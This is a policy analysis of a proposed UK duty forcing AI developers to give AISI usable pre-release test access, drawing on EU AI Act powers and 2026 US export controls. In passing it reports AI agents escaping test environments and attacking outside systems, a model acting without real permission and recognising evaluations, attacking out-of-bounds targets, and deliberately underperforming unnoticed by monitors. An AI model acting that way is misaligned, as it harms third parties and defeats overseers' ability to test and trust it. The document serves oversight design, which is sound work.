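A definition that covers these cases could read:

> (1) A developer offers a model in the United Kingdom if it makes the model available to anyone there, by any means and whether or not it charges.
>
> (2) This includes making the model available through an API, a cloud service, another company's product or a public download.
>
> (3) It also includes using the model to provide a service to people in the United Kingdom.
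>
> (4) A developer does not offer a model in the United Kingdom if it takes reasonable steps to stop people there from using it.

Subsection (3) borrows from the EU guidelines, which cover some models that a company uses internally, such as those essential to a service it sells. For downloads, a licence that merely forbids British use should not count as a reasonable step, since it would stop hardly anyone.

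The Act must also define when an updated model counts as new. If every update counted, AISI would always have a queue of models to test, but developers would keep old names to avoid testing if the rule covered only models with new names. The EU guidelines address a related question by making a firm that modifies someone else's model responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. That threshold would be a poor test for AISI, because removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that amount. A British rule should instead treat a model as new if the change materially increases a dangerous capability or weakens the safeguards.

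### The EU's reach and its power to evaluate models

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the company is in the EU or "in a third country" (Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*). Before placing a model on that market, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative based in the EU by written mandate (Article 54, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*). The appointment is therefore a condition of entry, and it gives officials someone in the EU they can contact.

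The EU does not, however, make a government test a condition of entry. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate the models themselves, and the Commission can check compliance. Its AI Office, which supervises these developers, normally starts by requesting information under Article 91. After consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states, it can evaluate a model under Article 92 if that information is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

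The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers began. Under Article 2, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a deadline and minimum speeds, and make the developer turn off logging that would record what the testers do. This is probably the most useful part of the EU rules for a British drafter. However, an Act should name weights expressly, because Article 92 does not mention them and a developer might argue that the regulation goes further than the Article allows.

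Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Under Article 101, a developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

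Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. Launching a model that no public body has tested does not break the Act, so the Commission could not use this power simply to gain time for a test. A UK testing condition would go further by making such a launch unlawful.

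### What the Commission has done with its powers

The powers began on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), although Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents developers before the AI Office. In some requests, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. In others, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

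The Commission's later requests concerned security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission contacted both companies in October and sent more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

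The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Formal investigations may open in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent the two companies only requests for information, as Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had therefore not used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models.

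The EU has nonetheless gained access to one model that an American company had restricted. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and limited it to vetted organisations because of its hacking abilities. In late May it offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. US restrictions on foreign users complicated negotiations over the type and scope of that access, which lasted months. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5 et GPT‑6*.

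It is hard to credit the AI Act with either result. Anthropic made its offer before the enforcement powers existed, the access went to ENISA rather than the AI Office, and the Commission attributed it to "constructive engagement". The prospect of a formal demand may have helped in the last weeks, but the Commission has not said so. AISI has no statutory power, yet it was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

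Four months is a short trial, and a power may influence companies before anyone uses it. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that an EU official told AFP that the trouble over access could recur and that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because it depends on American technology. Britain depends on the same technology and has a much smaller market, so a British minister would probably hesitate at least as much.

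### What the condition would miss

AISI's findings are most useful in the months before release, when the developer can still retrain the model or redesign its safeguards. A condition that takes effect only at launch comes too late for those changes. The EU has the same problem, because Article 3(63) of its AI Act excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

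The summer's incidents led to a dispute over this exclusion. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argued that the current rules do not apply to the testing phase. Regnier replied that the Commission could enforce the law from that phase onwards if a developer lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubt that the Act covers the incidents. Even if Regnier is right, his reading would let the Commission act only after something had gone wrong, and would not let it routinely examine unreleased models.

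A British Act could close part of this gap by requiring access a fixed number of weeks before launch. It could also copy the EU rule that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10^25 threshold, or of knowing that it will. Training at that scale takes long enough that AISI would hear of a model well before anyone could buy it. But the British duty would still depend on an intention to offer the model in the UK, which is hard to prove so early.

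The condition would largely not apply to models that a developer keeps for itself. Subsection (3) of the definition would cover a private model that runs a service for British customers, but not one that only writes the company's code or helps design its successor. Such a model could still escape and attack British computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and only the effects test discussed earlier would cover it.

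A developer can also lawfully avoid the condition by releasing a model only to American customers. British businesses would then be unable to use the model and AISI would have no right to test it, but criminals who gained access in America could still use it against British targets. Neither ENISA nor AISI received Mythos 5.1, and a British market-access condition would not have changed that if the model was not offered in Britain.

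Limited previews create a similar problem. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a few dozen organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. If one of those organisations were a British bank, the preview would count as an offer in the UK under the definition above. A developer might then leave British banks out of the next preview, because doing so would lose it little revenue, and those banks would miss the chance to repair their systems early. The Act could let a small, vetted preview go ahead immediately, provided AISI receives the model the same day.

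### When it becomes cheaper to delay or skip Britain

A developer will compare the cost of meeting the condition with what it earns in Britain. The example below uses an invented developer, and its inputs are assumptions rather than figures from any company's accounts:

- The developer has worldwide revenue of £30 billion a year and earns 3% of it, £900 million, in the UK. The UK's share of world economic output is a little over 3%, which is the basis for the estimate.
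- The new model would raise revenue by 20% wherever it is on sale. Half of the extra revenue is left after the cost of running the model.
- A successor replaces the model 26 weeks after the planned launch, whether or not Britain has had it.
- The test lasts eight weeks and costs the developer £2 million. That pays for ten engineers at £500,000 a year each, about £770,000 in total, and roughly £1.2 million for computing, security and lawyers. AISI pays its own staff.

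On these figures, the new model earns an extra £90 million a year in Britain, or £1.73 million a week, and an extra £57.7 million a week worldwide.

| Developer's choice | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the test before the planned launch | Test only | £2 million |
| Launch on time elsewhere and eight weeks late in the UK | £2m + (8 × £1.73m) | £15.8 million |
| Delay the launch everywhere by eight weeks | £2m + (8 × £57.7m) | £463.5 million |
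| Never offer this model in the UK | 26 × £1.73m | £45 million |

If the test would delay the launch at all, the developer saves money by delaying it only in Britain, where each day of delay costs about £250,000, compared with £8.2 million worldwide. If it could not launch separately in Britain, it would lose less by skipping the country once the worldwide delay exceeded about five days. That threshold hardly depends on the developer's size or profit margin, because it is roughly Britain's 3% share multiplied by the model's 26-week life. Doubling the British share to 6% raises the threshold only to about 11 days.

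A developer has much less reason to skip Britain if it can launch there late. Skipping would become cheaper only if the British delay reached nearly 25 weeks, when the model's successor would be about a week away. If the new model raised revenue by only 5%, that threshold would fall to about 21 weeks. A developer that expected to lose British customers permanently to a rival during the wait would have more reason to finish the test early.

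With the same test cost and percentages, however, a company that earned less than £40 million a year in the UK would lose money by taking the test, even with no delay. An eight-week delay in the UK would raise the break-even point to about £58 million. A new developer with a very capable model and few British customers could decide to stay out of the UK. The government could lower the break-even point by paying for the computing.

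For a large developer, the timing of the test matters far more than its price. Eight weeks of testing cost £2 million if they end before the planned launch and £15.8 million if they begin on that date, which also makes British customers wait. The Act should therefore let a developer start testing with AISI well before launch, alongside its own safety tests, and set a deadline after which it may launch even if AISI hasn't finished. The time allowed for testing should start only when the testers have working access. Otherwise, a developer could provide an account that barely works and wait for the deadline to pass.

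## Getting usable access to a model hosted in the United States

A testing deadline that starts when AISI gets working access will cause disputes unless the Act defines working access. A careless definition would let a developer comply by supplying an ordinary customer's login. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside testers need into access to the model, information about it, and time, and reports that developers often restrict all three.

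Access to a model can be graded by how much a tester can see and change. "Black-box" access lets the tester send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or lets the tester train the model further on new examples. "White-box" access lets the tester inspect and change all the internal calculations. A developer can provide much of this through a special API without sending anyone the weights.

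### What testers need beyond a login

Testers need a version close to the one the developer will release, or their results may describe a model that nobody uses. A statute can require the developer to supply that version by API. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the last 20 business days before release, and some of those changes may be fixes for problems the testers found. The Act should therefore require the developer to report later changes, without forbidding them.

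A developer may also release more than one version of a model. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be available only to a group of testers. An Act that required access to "the version offered to the public" would have given AISI the more restricted version. The Act should require access to the most capable version that anyone outside the company will receive.

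A version with reduced safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Some safeguards are filters outside the model, which a developer can switch off for one account. Others come from training the model to refuse, and removing those usually takes a separate "helpful-only" version. The developer can provide either the unfiltered model or the helpful-only version by API. A statute can easily require a developer to switch off its filters, but the developer may never have made a helpful-only version. The Act could require access to one wherever the developer has used one in its own tests. AISI would also need the normal version to test the safeguards.

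Testers also learn a lot from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes AISI tests of the model on simulated hacking challenges. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its chain of thought showed it had recognised the replies as automated. Astra also frequently considered whether the environment was a simulation, so its behaviour there is weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. Without the chain of thought, AISI would have had much less basis for either observation. An API can supply the chain of thought, and the Act should name it, because a developer might otherwise supply only a summary.

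The usage allowance is easy to overlook, but a tight limit can make a dangerous model look safe. According to AISI's 2026 research, raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

Testers also need enough runs to catch rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. At the second rate, 0.4%, a tester limited to 100 runs would have a 67% chance of seeing no attacks, and would need about 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

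No fixed number of runs would suit every test, so the statute should instead set a standard, most obviously the volume and speed of runs that the developer's own testers had. Regulations should add a minimum, because a developer that did little testing would otherwise have to give AISI very little access.

Documentation is simple to send and helps testers interpret their results. The most useful items are the model's standing instructions, its tools and settings, a list of its safeguards, and the developer's own test results. With the standing instructions, a tester can tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because its instructions told it to refuse. A statute can list these categories. Details of training data and safeguards are more sensitive because competitors or attackers could use them, so they would need strict confidentiality rules.

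The developer's internal results can be useful even if they stay confidential. Charnock and colleagues record that METR, an independent American evaluator, once obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such a statement discloses very little, and the Act could make the developer liable if it was false.

Contact with engineers works well by phone or message. It reveals set-up errors that a tester might otherwise mistake for limits of the model. The statute can require a named contact and a deadline for replies, but it can do little to ensure that the replies are helpful.

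Time is the easiest of these to write into law and probably the one developers most resist. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, an independent group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time testers can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Even developers need to repeat tests. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's published health scores 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

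The time needed for testing is also growing. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The Act could set a minimum of 20 working days and let regulations lengthen the period for models with stronger safeguards or much greater capabilities.

### What AISI and CAISI receive now

Ministers publish little about AISI's access. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had supplied their latest models before release, Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Most of the detail comes from publications by developers and AISI.

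AISI's access to US-built models can be deep. For its tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only versions and the chain of thought of the system that monitors the model for safety, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of how the safeguards work and their known weaknesses. AISI has also tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own models.

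Much less is public about how long the tests last. According to the Astra system card, Apollo had three days and could see the chain of thought for two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because it had little time and the model often recognised that it was being tested. The card describes in some detail the methods and results of AISI's tests of Astra's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), but not how long those tests lasted. A Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed only that AISI had tested Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

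Access also varies between models from the same company. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI could test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected US organisations. ITPro describes Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model whose pre-release evaluation did not include AISI.

CAISI's terms are only slightly clearer. NIST's announcement mentions versions with reduced safeguards and testing in classified environments, but not how long CAISI gets for testing. Classified testing could matter a good deal because officials may want to test a model with secret information, such as details of a weapon or an unpatched software flaw. An ordinary API would send that information through the developer's servers, so officials could not use one. A British duty that provided only remote access would rule out such tests unless the developer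 had servers the government had cleared for secret material.

### Where the testing should take place

AISI could test an American model remotely from London, on the developer's premises in the United States, or in a British facility that held a copy of the weights.

Remote access is the cheapest option and can start within hours. The weights stay where they are, which removes the most direct route to stealing them, though some risk remains. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, rates the risks of different kinds of access. It rates the risk of model theft through ordinary queries as medium, because someone can train an imitation on a model's answers. Google supported the project, which covered private evaluators, not government ones, and the paper describes its ratings as indicative.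 They are still a reasonable guide to what developers will worry about.

The drawback of remote access is that testers depend on the developer, which controls the servers and may be able to see the tests. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off logging for this reason, but the summer's incidents have made that harder to justify. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, including in evaluations, so that staff can stop dangerous behaviour. Switching off that monitoring during a hacking test would be reckless. A better rule would keep the automatic alarms running but bar the developer from keeping the transcripts or giving them to the teams that train its models.

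Testing on the developer's premises would let AISI staff examine the model's internal workings on the company's own machines. They could use supervised computers and speak to engineers in person. AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, so it might not have to fly people from London for each test, but it would have to pay enough technical staff to work there. The test could be better than a remote one, although AISI would still depend on the developer for the building and equipment. US restrictions on foreign nationals could apply to AISI's British staff in California as they do in London. The Act could oblige a developer to offer a place to test, but it could not give AISI a right to enter it.

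A copy of the weights in a British facility would make AISI far more independent. The developer could not close the account, watch the tests or change the model without telling AISI, and officials could use secret information in the tests. But AISI would need enough specialised hardware to run a frontier model, and the developer's software for running it efficiently. If AISI couldn't reproduce the developer's set-up, the model might perform worse than it does for customers, which would make the results less accurate.

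The security risk is also much higher, because nobody can recall weights once a thief has copied them. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals, including its weights, as a high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. They cite Meta's LLaMA, which appeared on a public file-sharing network in 2023 after Meta had given it to approved researchers. AISI's defences would have to withstand foreign intelligence services as well as the models it tests. In an experiment AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside one of its closed test environments identified the organisation running it and a human operator. In October AISI described security improvements to its tests and the work that remained.

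Remote access should therefore be the default. AISI based its findings about Astra on the model's actions and chain of thought, which a developer can supply without handing over the weights. But such evidence may become less reliable. OpenAI says that Astra, when instructed to, can deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. Examining a model's internal workings may help to detect this. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model. The Act should nonetheless include a power to require such access on the developer's own servers, either remotely or on site. Transferring the weights should require the developer's agreement.

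One possible compromise is a secure enclave, a protected system in which AISI could run tests on the model's weights without seeing them and without the developer seeing the tests. Charnock and colleagues think the technology must become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on it at scale, so the Act should permit enclaves without requiring them.

### How a company could comply and still make the test worthless

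A developer could meet a loosely worded duty in ways that defeat its purpose. The table lists the most likely ways, with wording that would prevent each and a check that would detect it.

| What the company does | Wording for the Act or regulations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the account a few days before launch | "The testing period is at least 20 working days and begins when the testers have working access" | Record the date of the first successful test with each required feature |
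| Supplies an early or weaker version | "The version intended for release and the most capable version offered to anyone outside the developer's group" | Compare digital fingerprints of the weights, and repeat some tests on the released version |
| Leaves some filters on | "With every filter switched off that the developer can switch off" | Send requests that the filters normally block |
| Sets a low usage limit or a slow connection | "At least the volume and speed available to the developer's own testers" | Inspect the usage records of the developer's own tests |
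| Withholds unfavourable internal results | "All results of the developer's own tests for the same risk" | Require a signed statement that they do not contradict AISI's findings |
| Ignores questions and faults | "A named engineer must reply within one working day, and the testing period stops while a fault prevents testing" | Keep a shared record of faults, questions and replies |
| Closes the account at launch, then changes the model | "Access continues for six months after release, and the developer must report material changes" | Repeat the same tests at intervals |

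The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Matching codes show that AISI tested the same weights that the company released, but a mismatch doesn't show how much the weights changed, because a small repair and months of retraining both change the code. The company also calculates the code on its own servers, so it could supply a false one. Repeating a few hundred tests after launch is a more useful check, and the company can't easily prevent it. AISI would have to compare how often the model gives a certain kind of response, because the same model may answer the same question differently each time.

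The check for hidden filters can also mislead. A model may refuse a dangerous request because a filter is still on or because it was trained to refuse. Testers can usually tell the difference if they can see the filters' responses and the model's chain of thought, which is another reason to name both in the Act.

A developer may have a good reason to interrupt a test. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after its model took unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, according to eWeek. Under a duty with no safety exception, Anthropic might have had to choose between breaking the law and letting a dangerous test continue. But an open-ended exception would give any reluctant company an excuse to interrupt testing. The Act could instead let a developer immediately suspend the dangerous part of a test, provided it gives written reasons within a day and keeps the rest of the access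 open. Time lost before the two sides agreed on containment would not count towards the testing period.

The Act should also set a security standard that AISI's test environment must meet, and have another body, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, check regularly that it does. Otherwise, a developer could refuse access on the ground that AISI's security was inadequate, and a court would have to decide that technical question as the launch date approached.

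### When engineers do not cooperate

The published record suggests that cooperation from developers makes testing much more effective. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session under certain conditions. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The law firm says deep access and sustained contact led to more sophisticated discoveries and faster repairs. These projects were voluntary, so they don't show how much of the benefit would remain if companies were compelled to take part.

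An unwilling engineer can answer every question truthfully without mentioning that the model performs far better with a different prompt. AISI also helps the companies. According to eWeek, after the July incident Anthropic was reviewing AISI's transcripts as part of a wider look at its own security testing. If the relationship became adversarial, both sides would share less.

Existing British powers only partly solve this problem. The CMA's power to require a specified test and Ofcom's power to watch a test remotely both depend on officials knowing what to ask for and recognising when it has been done badly. The Commission's power to demand the same access as a developer's employees suits this problem better, because officials don't have to list every useful tool in advance. The technical help required by ControlAI's bill would fill another gap. But no one has yet tried either on an unwilling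 frontier developer.

The sensible course is to keep the voluntary agreements and use the statutory duty as a fallback. AISI would not issue a notice to a developer that kept to an agreement giving AISI at least the statutory level of access. The developer could still share more than the minimum, and AISI could issue a notice if the developer stopped complying. This might also reduce the risk that developers provide only what the statute lists.

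With poor cooperation, AISI could still measure whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack, because it has its own tests and experts. Safeguard testing would suffer more, because it depends on knowing how the filters work and on engineers to fix the problems testers find.

If AISI finds a dangerous capability despite poor access, the finding is still valid, but if it finds nothing, the reason may be that the company gave it too little help. AISI should therefore publish the model version, time and usage allowance it received with every result, and the Act should let it declare a test incomplete. Under a market-access condition, a developer responsible for a test being incomplete could not launch the model in Britain.

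## When the US government forbids or delays sharing a model

A test can also be incomplete because the US government has told the developer not to share the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a legal order against sharing with any foreigners, including AISI. In September the White House reportedly asked two developers to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. How much a British testing duty could have achieved in each case depends largely on whether the US instruction was legally binding.

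### The executive order and the June export controls

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. It gave a group of agencies, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

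The scheme is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore gave developers no legal ground for refusing a British tester, but it did give the US government access first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the scheme's classified threshold with the EU's published powers to demand access. Because the threshold is secret, British officials cannot tell from outside whether a model is under American review, so a testing duty would have to require the developer to tell them.

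Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that specified exports need a licence. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way past the safeguards.

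Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic still switched both models off for all customers, while older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On the same day OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in response to a government request rather than a legal order like Anthropic's. Officials cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

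The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic could then release Fable 5 widely, but it restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved US organisations, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 by late July, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was doing so by September. The restrictions on ordinary customers evidently did not prevent government testers from getting access.

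### The September request and the October announcement

The order's voluntary framework was due by 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer that joined may have made a promise to the US government that conflicts with a British testing duty.

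On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. That month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a Commons committee about his institute's lack of access. His letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, said Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The quotation does not explain why. British officials were worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, according to ITPro's summary of a Financial Times report.

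On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the White House wanted to make US systems secure first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard carried. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover those models.

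The official's description of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, unless American officials had already finished with Astra. It is also unclear how far the companies complied. Mint says Anthropic appears to have followed the request, but its evidence is Mythos 5.1, which came out more than three weeks before the report. The reports describe no licence requirement or penalty, so a British court would have to treat the White House's message as a request.

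On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He said Britain had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" before release. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg article in NDTV Profit, called the outcome a reversal of US policy. Narayan partly credited a meeting of AI developers that the King had hosted in Scotland.

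The announcement did not name every model, and ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to any model beyond Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. He based his confidence on "the conversations we've had". Britain had therefore recovered access without a statute, but Washington could still change the terms.

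US officials met the companies again on 3 December to discuss a voluntary safety accord the companies had signed with the administration. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists milestones on auditors, board committees and internal controls, but none that settles when a foreign government may see a model.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

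The June letter's legal basis indicates what kinds of British access Washington could most easily block again. The Commerce Department cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Britain is not one of those countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

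The letter was also new in treating the model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 Biden administration rule had covered some models' weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. More surprisingly, the letter treated access through an API as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Mayer Brown wrote. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

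American law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This applies only if the company "releases" the technology or its source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access is not a release. Someone using Fable never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

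The Commerce Department could argue that a user can still copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay replies that the regulations exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though experts can use it to reconstruct the source code, slowly and imperfectly.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that a particular answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. However, the June letter named two whole models and did not identify any such items.

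These objections are convincing for ordinary API use but weaker for much of the other access AISI needs. The essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and sending the weights to a British facility would be an export in the ordinary sense. Internal documents about how a developer built a model, and perhaps white-box access, also resemble controlled technology more than a chatbot's answers do. The deeper the access a British Act required, the stronger the legal case for an American licence requirement. The Act should therefore list each kind of access separately, so that a restriction on weights would not excuse a developer from providing API access.

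No American court is known to have ruled on the legal theory behind the June order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court had little left to set aside.

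A customer brought the case. Anthropic had publicly criticised the order but obeyed it. According to TechRadar's *Way out of line*, the complaint said Anthropic obeyed "under threat of enforcement consequences". A British drafter should therefore expect other developers to obey an American order even when its legal basis is doubtful.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a rule on remote access, but it did not resolve this question. The rule concerns chips and servers, not AI models, despite the title of the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It requires a licence to export advanced chips for data centres that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, but it does not treat each remote session as an export. It also formally removed the Biden administration's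 export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For now, a new restriction on AISI would probably be another letter to a single company, which can arrive without warning.

### When obeying one government means disobeying the other

Suppose British law had required access in June and AISI had served a notice on Anthropic the day after the letter. Anthropic could have refused and faced a British penalty, or complied without a licence and risked prosecution in the United States, where wilfully breaching export controls can lead to prison. Sending AISI's American employees would probably not have helped, because the American definition of a foreign person includes organisations formed abroad.

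English courts do not automatically excuse a company because a foreign government has forbidden it to act. In 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets, and Bankers Trust, a New York bank, refused to repay money that a Libyan bank held with its London branch. The High Court ordered Bankers Trust to pay, because English law governed the London account and the bank could repay the money without acting in New York. An AI developer would have a stronger argument that the two countries' laws conflict, because giving testers an account on a model hosted in Virginia or California requires it to act where the US ban applies.

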